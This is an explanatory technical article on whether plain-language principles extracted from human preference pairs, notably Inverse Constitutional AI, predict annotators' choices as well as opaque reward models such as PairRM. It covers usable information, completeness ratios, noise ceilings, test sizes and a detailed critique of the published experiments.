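# Do written reasons predict human approval better than an opaque reward model?

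## What it means for written reasons to add predictive power

Companies that build AI chatbots tune them partly on human choices. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the label recording the pick make up a preference pair, and public collections hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena also uses crowdsourced choices between answers to rank finished models.

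A preference pair records which answer an annotator chose but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither a reward model nor a summary statistic can explain why one text was preferred to another, and that annotators sometimes favour assertive or grammatical answers over true ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on training reward models from carefully checked data, attributes the problem to the data format, which doesn't record the difference between the two answers that drove the choice.

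Researchers have extracted written reasons from people's choices and used them to predict new choices. If a page of plain-language rules predicted people's approval as well as a neural network does, developers could read what they were training a chatbot to do, and edit it. Experiments can test whether the rules come close, but "close" can mean several things, and a single accuracy figure often doesn't show which one is meant.

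### The opaque predictor and the written ones

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The network assigns each answer a score $r$, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ for prompt $x$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

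Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training procedure, which adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made. The resulting reward model is opaque because it outputs a number without a reason.

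The formula scores each answer without reference to its rival, so the model cannot express a rule that depends on looking at both together. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' choices between AI-made graphics, includes a small test of this. A network that scored each image separately reached 58.3% accuracy, and one that took in both images at once reached 61.1%. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, does not have this limit because its prompt includes both answers, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes.

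The written alternatives all use rationales, which are natural-language statements of why one answer is preferable. A principle is a general rule meant to hold across many pairs, such as "select the more concise response", and a constitution is a short list of principles meant to account for a whole dataset. Inverse Constitutional AI extracts a constitution from preference pairs. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers, often written for a single prompt. Some systems instead use concepts, which are named properties such as politeness, and score them before making a prediction. An annotator's note explaining her choice is also a rationale.

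These texts need an executor to pick an answer. The executor is whatever turns a list of principles into a decision, such as an LLM judge, a majority vote among the principles, a regression or a decision tree.

### Replacement, increment and attribution

This invented example compares four predictors on the same set of new preference pairs. An opaque reward model picks the same answer as the person 70% of the time. An LLM judge prompted with a constitution does so 65% of the time, and the same judge without a constitution (the default judge) does so 64% of the time. The reward model reaches 71% when it is retrained to also receive a written rationale for each pair.

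The replacement question is whether a predictor that uses only rationales can stand in for the opaque one. Here the rationale-only predictor scores 65% and the opaque one 70%. Someone who needs a legible system, for example for an audit, might well accept the five-point loss.

Increment is the question whether a strong predictor improves when it gets rationales as well. It compares 71% with 70%. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, a paper on scoring free-text explanations, write the comparison as

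$$\text{Perf}[f(Y \mid X,R)] - \text{Perf}[f(Y \mid X)]$$

where $X$ is the input (here the prompt and both answers), $Y$ the label, $R$ the rationale and $f$ the predictor. The answer to this can be no even when the replacement works perfectly. If a rubric captured everything the reward model had learned, it would be an excellent substitute and a useless supplement.

Attribution means working out how much of the accuracy comes from the text and how much from the model that applies it. Comparing 65% with 64% makes the constitution look much less impressive than the 65% alone. A modern language model has learned a great deal about what people like before it sees any principle. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that accuracy "under a constitution" is really the accuracy of a constitution–executor system, where the executor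 is the model applying the principles. The list of principles does not specify what to do when brevity conflicts with correctness, or which principles apply to a request for a poem, so the executor fills in the missing rules.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the constitution has only one principle, "select the better response". An LLM judge given that text would score about as well as the default judge, perhaps very well, but the principle would not explain why people prefer one response to another.

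### Why reasons drawn from the answers cannot help an ideal predictor

Information theory puts a hard limit on the increment. It measures the uncertainty about the label as entropy, $H$, in bits; a fair coin flip has one bit. What a rationale adds for someone who already has the prompt and both answers is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;R \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X,R)$$

Now suppose that a language model wrote $R$ by looking only at the prompt and the two answers, so that $R = g(X)$ for some procedure $g$. Anyone who has $X$ can then compute $R$, so conditioning on both $X$ and $R$ is the same as conditioning on $X$ alone. The two entropies are equal, and $I(Y;R \mid X) = 0$. This also holds if the model writes $R$ with some randomness, as long as that randomness is independent of the annotator's choice. A constitution also adds no information about any particular pair,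 because its text is the same for every pair in the test.

This argument concerns an ideal predictor, one that outputs the true probability of each choice for every possible pair, so it doesn't prove that written reasons are pointless. No such predictor exists, and written reasons can help a real one in four ways.

- **Limited data.** A network trained on a few hundred pairs has thousands of textual features to choose from and cannot tell which ones matter. The principle "select the more concise response" narrows the search to one of them.
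- **Limited computation.** Suppose one answer contains a false step in a long calculation. The error is in the text, and an ideal predictor would find it, but a small network may not. A rationale that points to the false step spares the network the search.
- **Knowledge the writing model brings.** A language model trained on a large part of the internet may have learned that a statute cited in one answer is no longer in force, which the preference data could never teach.
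- **Facts about the annotator.** A person may write that she chose the shorter answer because she was reading on a phone. The two answers do not contain that fact. Here $R$ is no longer a function of $X$, and the information can be positive even for an ideal predictor.

Leakage can look like the last case. If an annotator or a model writes its reason after seeing the label, the reason can reveal the label. A predictor given that reason will do very well without having learned why people prefer what they do, and the stated reasons will get credit for accuracy that came from the label.

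A rationale can leak the label even without a phrase like "answer B is better". *READER* (2026) is a system that detects AI-written text and gives a rationale with each verdict. Its developers used a simple classifier, a logistic regression on top of a standard text encoder, to recover the verdicts from the rationales. It did so almost perfectly, scoring 0.9997, and still scored 0.998 after they deleted the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales. A detector's rationale should match its verdict, but in a preference experiment, a rationale written with the label in view could reveal that label in the same way.

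Chen and colleagues address the related problem of vacuous rationales, which merely restate the question and answer as a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", a vacuous rationale is "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two earlier accuracy-based measures scored such sentences highly. Their measure, REV, compares a predictor that receives only the vacuous sentence with one that also receives the real rationale, so only what the rationale adds to the restated answer counts toward its score.

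### Usable information

The conditional-information argument fails for real predictors because Shannon's theory assumes unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages carry as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decode them. But they are useless to a reader until someone breaks the code.

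Their remedy is to fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for instance all the settings of one neural network, and ask what the best member of that family can extract. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$, on seeing $X$, gives to the label that occurred. The V-information, or usable information, is the reduction in this uncertainty that the input brings about. It equals the uncertainty left to the best member of the family when it sees no input at all, minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

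If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this becomes Shannon's mutual information again. With any smaller family, processing the input can create usable information, as decryption does. *Conditional probing* (2021) extended the idea to information beyond a baseline, which gives the increment question its proper form:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X,R)$$

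This can be above zero even when a model computed $R$ entirely from $X$.

Real preference data provides a small example. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to predict which of two Reddit comments had more upvotes. The full text gave the model 0.117 bits of usable information out of a possible one bit. The difference in length between the two comments gave 0.066 bits on its own, and the full text added 0.069 bits to a model that already had the length difference. The last two figures sum to 0.135 bits, so T5-base did slightly better with the text and the length difference than with the text alone, although anyone could compute the length difference from the text. A gain from rationales would take the same form. The surplus of 0.018 bits is small and comes from separately estimated quantities, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

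*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", so how much predictive power a rationale adds depends on the model using it. A note that one answer is 300 words longer may help T5-base but not a larger network that already tracks length. A positive result with a weak predictor therefore doesn't show that the rationale would help a strong one.

### Accuracy, log loss and recovered share

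The usual measure of predictive power is held-out accuracy, which is how often a predictor picks the same answer as the person on preference pairs that weren't used to fit it. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is easy to interpret and works for executors that output only a choice, but it doesn't distinguish a prediction made with 51% confidence from one made with 99%.

Log loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the person's choice. A predictor that always outputs 50% has a log loss of one bit. One that outputs 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 bits when it is wrong, so log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. For a trained predictor on evenly balanced labels, one bit minus the log loss estimates its usable information.

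Neither number means much until one knows how predictable the choices are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the point with two forecasts. An accuracy of 55% would be a triumph for the direction of a stock price and a disgrace for the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan therefore proposed a ratio, which they call completeness:

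$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule such as guessing, $E_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the theory, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same inputs. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best of the tested models of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

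To estimate the best possible error they looked up, for each distinct input, the prediction that had worked best in the training data. That requires many observations of the same input. It works for a few dozen lotteries, but preference datasets rarely collect more than a handful of judgements on any one pair of long answers, and a new pair is not in the table at all. The practical substitute is to put the opaque predictor in the place of the best one. The resulting ratio is the recovered share:

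$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the legible predictor} - 50\%}{\text{accuracy of the opaque predictor} - 50\%}$$

With a legible predictor at 65% and an opaque one at 70%, that is 15/20, or 75% of the signal above chance.

This substitution overstates the legible predictor's completeness. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a machine-learning algorithm may fall short of the best achievable performance, so its own performance is only a lower bound. If the best achievable accuracy in the example were 80%, the legible predictor's completeness would be 15/30, or 50%, and the opaque one's would be 67%, but the recovered share would still be 75%. A high recovered share can therefore result from good written reasons or from a poor reward model. The ratio is also unstable when both accuracies are near chance. For example, if the legible predictor is 54% accurate and the opaque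 one 55%, the recovered share is 80%.

The recovered share also depends on the measure used. Suppose that both predictors in the example state honest and constant confidence, so that the first always outputs 65% and the second always 70%. Their usable information is then 0.066 and 0.119 bits, and the recovered share falls from 75% to about 56%. T5-base extracted almost exactly those amounts of information from the length difference and from the full text of the Reddit comments, which suggests that a written theory may need little content to reach 65%.

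The ratio also doesn't measure how much behaviour a theory rules out. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, a 2020 paper on economic models, therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which is roughly how much conceivable behaviour a theory would fail to fit. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, adds that held-out testing guards against overfitting but doesn't distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the rule being tested is still chosen using the data. When Einsiedler took parameter values from earlier literature instead of fitting them to the experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory 85%, and disappointment aversion only 3%. Nearly all of disappointment aversion's apparent success had come from the fitting. For written principles, the default judge serves a similar purpose,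 since its accuracy is what the executor achieves before anyone extracts a principle from the data.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

No predictor that has only the prompt and the answers can reach 100% accuracy, because people shown the same pair choose differently. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the standard assumption that each pair has some probability $p$ that a member of the population prefers the first answer, and that the recorded label is one random draw. The best strategy is to always predict the majority's choice, which is correct with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The average of this probability over all pairs is the noise ceiling.

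Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much turns on what counts as the right answer. Imagine that every pair splits the population 80 to 20. Two random annotators then agree on 68% of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A predictor scored against a single annotator can reach 80%, and one scored against the majority of five annotators can reach 94%. The agreement between annotators, which authors sometimes quote as the human limit, is not a limit at all. If every pair is equally noisy, one can work backwards from it. The formula in *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planning, reduces in the two-way case to

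$$r = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

where $A$ is the agreement between two annotators and $r$ the ceiling for a single label. An agreement of 0.68 gives back 0.80.

Real pairs vary in how noisy they are, and datasets seldom have enough annotators per pair to estimate each $p$. *TASTE* had five designers judge every pair. It reports a reference level of 74.1%, the chance that a randomly chosen designer sides with the panel's majority, and a second of 76.7% for a predictor that is perfect on clear majorities and guesses on 3–2 splits, which made up 47% of pairs. Its best trained model reached 61.1%. These reference levels may be too high, because small panels make people look more predictable than they are. If five designers chose by tossing coins, each would side with the panel's majority about 69% of the time, though no predictor could beat 50% on their choices. Inoshita had the same problem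 with emotion labels from about three annotators per text, where estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the estimator.

Annotators often disagree about which chatbot answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) found clear disagreement on 39% of the answer pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt, and the paper attributes most disagreements to taste rather than error. That matters for written reasons because taste, unlike random error, can be predicted. Disagreement limits the accuracy of predictors that have only the text, but a rationale that conveys what a particular annotator likes could raise accuracy above that limit.

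### How large a test has to be

In many comparisons, legible and opaque predictors differ by only a few points of accuracy, and the tests are often small. If a predictor's true accuracy is $a$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Findeis and colleagues used test sets of 65 pairs in one of their main experiments. At 68% accuracy, the standard error on 65 pairs is 5.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%. They averaged over six random draws of the data, and if the six test sets were fully independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.4 points. A single test of 500 pairs would have a standard error of 2.1 points.

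Running both predictors on the same pairs helps, because the pairs on which both are right or both are wrong drop out of the comparison. What counts is the share $d$ of pairs on which exactly one of them is right. To detect a true difference in accuracy of $\delta$ with 80% power, meaning four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

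pairs. Suppose that the two predictors differ in correctness on 20% of pairs and that one is 2 points better, so that it alone is right on 11% and its rival alone on 9%. Then $n \approx 7.84 \times 0.20 / 0.0004$, or about 3,900 pairs. Separate test sets for the two predictors would take about 8,400 pairs each. A 5-point difference is far easier, at around 630 shared pairs. On 65 pairs only 13 or so would separate the two predictors at all, and the smallest difference that the test would reliably catch is about 15 points.

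## Inverse Constitutional AI against a fine-tuned reward model

Findeis and colleagues tested written principles and a trained reward model on the same human choices. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reverses a training method called constitutional AI. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers using a list of principles it receives in advance. ICAI starts with existing judgements and tries to derive the principles from them.

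Formally, the goal is to find

$$\arg\max_{c} \big\{ \text{agreement}(p_o, p_M(c)) \ \text{ s.t. } \ |c| \le n \big\}$$

where $c$ is a constitution of at most $n$ principles, $p_o$ are the original labels, and $p_M(c)$ are the labels that a language model $M$ gives when its prompt contains $c$. Agreement is the percentage of preference pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The model $M$ is part of the definition, so the best list for GPT-4o may be a poor one for another model. The definition also doesn't require the annotators to have had these principles in mind, and quite different lists can reach the same agreement.

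### From preference pairs to five principles

Nobody can search through every possible list, so the algorithm approximates the goal in five steps.

1. A language model reads one preference pair at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this with two different prompts. One asks for rules in general. The other claims that the purpose of the selection was to find bad answers, and asks for rules that pick out bad traits.
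2. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the rules into groups.
3. The algorithm draws one rule at random from each group and drops the others, which removes most near-duplicates.
4. The language model goes back through the training pairs and records, for each remaining rule, whether the rule favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply. Comparing these votes with the human labels gives each rule a count of correct, incorrect and irrelevant votes.
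5. The algorithm discards rules that don't help to reproduce the labels, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$, which was five in the main experiments.

An LLM judge then receives the list and a new pair, with instructions to follow the rules if they apply and to choose at random if they don't.

The ranking in step 5 favours broad rules. A rule that applies to 60 training pairs and is right on 36 has a net score of 12, so it ranks above a rule that applies to only 10 pairs and is right on all of them, which has a net score of 10. Step 5 also scores each rule separately, so two rules that are right on the same pairs can both make the list, although the second adds little. An optional extra round of clustering reduces this overlap, but the algorithm never compares whole lists with each other, which the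 formal goal requires.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on 30 artificial pairs built from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 37.8% of the labels as a default judge and 86.7% with an extracted constitution. They tested on the same 30 pairs they used for extraction, so this shows only that the method can work.

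The best of these constitutions also shows why someone might want a predictor they can read. It reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, and one of its principles favours the response that focuses on "the color blue". It could not have scored so well with the colour backwards, so the labels probably favoured blue, contrary to the paper's description. A reward model tuned on the same pairs reproduced all 30 labels, but nobody could have spotted the discrepancy from its scores.

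### Original and flipped human labels

The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 preference pairs, each labeled by four annotators. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label and broke ties at random. In each of six runs, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them.

Findeis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so that the "preferred" answer was the one most people had rejected. This tests whether the algorithm can extract preferences that differ from the judge's. On the original labels, they hoped only to match the default judge, because developers had already trained GPT-4o on general human preferences, which leaves a constitution little room to improve its accuracy.

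The reward model was PairRM, a publicly available network with 400 million parameters. Unlike a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, it reads the prompt and both answers together. Findeis and colleagues tested it as released, then again after fine-tuning it on 55 of the 65 training pairs and using the other 10 to choose the best version.

They also adapted PopAlign, a method for generating training data, into a judge that writes its own principles. For each new pair of answers, the language model first describes what would make an answer good or bad, then chooses one. It is given no human labels, so any benefit must come from writing down reasons rather than from learning what these annotators liked.

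| Predictor | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default judge | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, default judge with its choices inverted | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o with the extracted constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o writing its own principles (PopAlign) | 69.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, default judge | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with the extracted constitution | 67.4% | 39.5% |
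| PairRM as released | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| PairRM after tuning | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o with a constitution came within a point of the tuned reward model, PairRM, which gives a recovered share of 96%. The share falls to 82% when measured against the default judge, which is also an opaque predictor and a better one than PairRM.

GPT-4o scored about four points lower with a constitution than without one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge focuses on the short list of rules even where its unaided judgement would have been more nuanced. The instruction to choose at random when no rule applies may also have lowered the score, since a judge that follows it ignores its own judgement on those pairs.

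The PopAlign principles, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any labels, did as well as the ones it extracted from 65 labelled pairs, which makes the extracted constitution look even less useful. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the extracted constitution and PopAlign both raised accuracy by two or three points. This fits the idea that written reasons help weaker predictors more, but the gain doesn't seem to depend on learning the reasons from the annotators.

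All of these differences are small for a test of 65 pairs. PairRM's 69.2% is 45 correct answers, and the constitution averaged 44.5. Averaging over six runs may not have helped much, because the runs probably shared most of their test pairs. Findeis and colleagues describe a random split for each run, but the default GPT-4o judge got between 46 and 48 pairs right every time, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Six independent test sets should have produced a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. We can't determine from the original labels whether the constitution or PairRM is the better predictor.

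The flipped labels produced a gap too large to blame on chance. GPT-4o with a constitution reached 66.4%, and the tuned PairRM only 38.5%.

### A single instruction beats the list

On the flipped labels, the default judge is right only 27% of the time, so simply inverting its choices gives 72.3% accuracy, about six points more than the extracted constitution. Ten labelled pairs would usually be enough to notice the problem, because a judge this bad has about a 90% chance of getting most of them wrong.

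Nobody told the algorithm that the labels were flipped. Findeis and colleagues also point out that inverting the judge only works when the preferences in the data are the exact opposite of the judge's, which is rare in practice. Still, a constitution could do well on this test by conveying only that the worse answer wins.

The extracted lists seem to have worked largely in this way. The best one includes principles favouring "simpler, less engaging language" and "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may push the judge into an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover.

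Their experiments with duplicates support the same conclusion. When they did not remove near-identical principles, accuracy on the flipped labels rose from 66.4% to 70.0%. A repeated principle adds no new content, but it may make the overall direction clearer to the judge. In another change, they had the model propose principles from five preference pairs at a time, which raised accuracy to 72.1%, level with the inverted judge.

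The judge also has to be capable of following a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below chance with the same constitutions that raised GPT-4o to 66.4%. Findeis and colleagues then tested the constitution that had done best on the training pairs with two models from another company. Claude 3 Opus rose from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%, both roughly ten points below the 70.0% GPT-4o reached with that constitution. Clifford and colleagues later studied directly how results depend on the model applying the constitution.

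### Why the contest with PairRM is uneven

Findeis and colleagues repeated the flipped-label test with all 648 pairs, half for training and half for testing. GPT-4o scored 61.5% with a constitution and 33.8% without one. The fine-tuned PairRM scored 50.0%, so training had removed its original preferences but had not yet taught it the flipped ones. The constitution's lead shrank from 28 points to about 11.

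The larger test set was harder for GPT-4o generally, so the constitution's lower score there doesn't mean that more data made it worse. An inverted default judge would have scored about 66% on that set. The constitution recovered 74% of the inverted judge's accuracy above chance in the small experiment and 71% in the large one, so five times as much data apparently didn't improve it.

How much the extra data helped PairRM is less clear, because the paper gives two sets of scores for the small experiment. The main results put PairRM at 35.4% before tuning and 38.5% after, but the paper gives 37.4% and 46.6% when it compares the small experiment with the larger one. A score of 46.6% is impossible on the small test set of 65, but it matches 151 correct answers out of 324 on the large one. The second set of scores therefore probably comes from tuning PairRM on the small training set and testing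 it on the large test set. If so, the extra data raised PairRM's score by 3.4 points.

GPT-4o had already learned about language and human preferences from an enormous amount of text, and it only needed to follow a new instruction. PairRM is a small network that had to unlearn its earlier training from 55 examples. The 10 pairs held back were too few to choose its best version reliably, since each pair changes the measured accuracy by ten points. Findeis and colleagues attribute PairRM's poor result to the limited data and its sensitivity to training settings.

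So the gap on flipped labels mostly reflects how easily each model adapts to them, and is little evidence of whether legible predictors are better than opaque ones. A fairer test would tune a large language model as a reward model on the 65 pairs and compare it with the same model applying a constitution. An easier test would put the labelled pairs in GPT-4o's prompt as examples. If the examples did as well as the constitution, the written principles would be a readable summary of the data but not a better way to predict from it. The experiments include neither comparison.

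Findeis and colleagues concede that a reward model trained on extensive data may beat their method, and that an opaque reward model may be preferable when accuracy matters most. They say ICAI's advantages are that people can read and edit the result and that it needs little data or money. Each AlpacaEval run cost them about $2.20 in fees. Their experiments don't measure how much accuracy a company that trains reward models on tens of thousands of pairs would lose by using a constitution instead.

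### What testing the principles contributes

Findeis and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones matter. Dropping steps 4 and 5 reduced accuracy the most. It left a constitution of randomly selected principles that had not been tested against the labels. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 40.8% with GPT-4o on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, and from 86.7% to 51.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the artificial cat, colour and ice cream pairs.

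A language model had proposed each untested principle to explain a real choice in the training data. These principles raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 14 points from the default 26.9%, and testing and filtering added another 26 points. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, but that reason often predicts the next choice poorly.

The size of the drop depends partly on how the algorithm generates candidate rules. One of its two prompts elicits rules that select bad answers, so some candidates contradict others. Testing filters out the rules that point the wrong way, while random selection gives the judge contradictory ones. The ablation therefore doesn't separate the benefit of finding which traits matter from the benefit of finding out whether annotators liked or disliked them.

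The same prompt may explain some odd wording. The best constitution for the original AlpacaEval labels begins by favouring the response that "includes redundant information", and principles favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of the six runs. Annotators probably didn't want redundancy. They may have preferred fuller answers, which the language model could only describe as a fault because the prompt demanded a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues also doubt that annotators consciously followed this principle, but they consider it a reason to inspect the data.

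The study of biases in Inverse Constitutional AI gives a better idea of how well individual principles predict choices, because it used about 13,000 pairs. The study generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected the ones that looked like undesirable biases, and had GPT-4o-mini apply each one separately. The principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly every pair from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of choices by people from many countries, and matched the human choice 57.1% and 57.7% of the time, respectively. On AlpacaEval, the figure was 52.2%.

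A preference for numbered lists was far more accurate on AlpacaEval, at 73.4%, but it applied to only 12.2% of pairs. Someone who followed that rule and guessed at random on the remaining pairs would be right 52.9% of the time. The researchers selected these principles because they seemed suspicious, so better single predictors may exist. Still, a judge that scores 68% with five short principles is probably relying on much more than those principles.

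### Individual users and groups

Most real preferences fall somewhere between the judge's and their exact opposite, so a constitution might be most useful for a person or group with unusual tastes. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two groups of PRISM participants, each group born in a different region. For Group A, they used 30 pairs in which a participant had chosen Mistral-7b's answer over another model's. For Group B, they used 80 pairs in which a participant had rejected Llama-2-7b's answer.

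| GPT-4o judge | Group A's choices | Group B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| With Group A's constitution | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| With Group B's constitution | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Each group's own constitution did best, and Group A's lists consistently favoured concise answers. But there was no separate test set. The algorithm chose principles that matched these labels, and the same labels were then used to score them. Even meaningless rules can score well this way. Suppose the algorithm tested 100 of them, each with a 50% chance of matching any given label. The best would match about 22 of Group A's 30 labels, or 73%.

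The choice of pairs causes a second problem. Mistral-7b wrote the winning answer in every one of Group A's pairs, so any rule that selects for Mistral-7b's style will reproduce the labels. If its answers were usually shorter than its rivals', "select the concise response" would predict the labels well even if participants had chosen the answers for their content. Findeis and colleagues consider the missing test set acceptable because they wanted to explain existing data, but the PRISM figures provide very little evidence of predictive power.

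The same goes for their constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena users, who had supplied 12 and 9 choices. Each user's own constitution beat the default judge by about one pair or less on average. One principle for the first user was to select the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", which seems to reflect a single conversation more than a preference that would predict the user's next choice.

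In a further experiment, Findeis and colleagues did use new pairs. Their dataset came from the AI company Anthropic, and annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They extracted constitutions from 100 training pairs from each half and tested them on 1,000 new pairs from each half, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The constitutions beat the default judge on both halves but didn't transfer well from one half to the other. This is better evidence that extracted principles can add accuracy, since the labels were real, unflipped and held out. However, the experiment didn't compare the constitutions with a reward model.

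### Later versions of the algorithm

In an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Timothy Kostolansky (2024) independently developed a version of the procedure that reverses the first two steps. It groups similar preference pairs and then asks a language model for principles that explain each group. Kostolansky concludes that this approach failed to extract a constitution because the pairs clustered by topic rather than by the reason for the preference. For example, two pairs about cooking may be grouped together even though the annotator chose the answer in one pair for its brevity and the answer in the other for its accuracy.

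Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, kept the original order but objected to the quality of the candidate principles. In their trial runs, the algorithm had proposed a principle that favoured responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. In their first version, they ask for more general principles and replace the random draw in step 3 with the principle closest to the centre of its group. In their second version, they also return to grouping preference pairs, but by the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which should reduce the influence of the topic. They measure that difference separately for content, style and sentiment, then ask for principles that explain three similar pairs at once.

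| Test data | Original ICAI | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs built from known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, and Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The five-point gain on 500 test pairs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. On the harmlessness data, which people labeled, accuracy barely changed. A deliberately irrelevant constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same data, only about four points below the extracted principles.

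They report a single score for each version, with no measure of how much it would vary between extractions. In the flipped-label test by Findeis and colleagues, constitutions produced by the same algorithm scored from 53.8% to 72.3%. A constitution's higher score could therefore be due to a better algorithm or to chance.

More recent work looks for richer explanations of each choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extends ICAI to use reasons given by people. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model debate each preference pair as several personas, extracts principles from the competing explanations, and applies them with either an LLM judge or a decision tree. On two benchmarks of creative writing and other creative tasks, it reports better average prediction than earlier principle-based methods and than prompting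 a model to deliberate before it chooses. Those methods also rely on prompted language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the new constitutions would predict choices relative to a reward model trained on the same data.

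## The same principles applied by different executors

Clifford and colleagues tested how much a constitution's accuracy depends on its executor by keeping the principles fixed and changing the executor. If all the predictive power came from the written principles, any sensible executor should make much the same choices.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer is the language model that reads labelled preference pairs and writes the principles. The annotator takes a principle and a pair of answers, and either votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not applicable. The executor makes the final choice.

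Some executors use only the principles' votes, where $v_j$ is $+1$ if principle $j$ favours answer A, $-1$ if it favours B and $0$ if it doesn't apply. Majority vote picks A when $\sum_j v_j > 0$. Priority vote goes down the list in a fixed order and takes the first vote that isn't zero. A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and each result determines which principle it checks next. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, adds up the outputs of many small trees. An LLM judge ignores the votes and instead reads the list of principles, the prompt and both answers.

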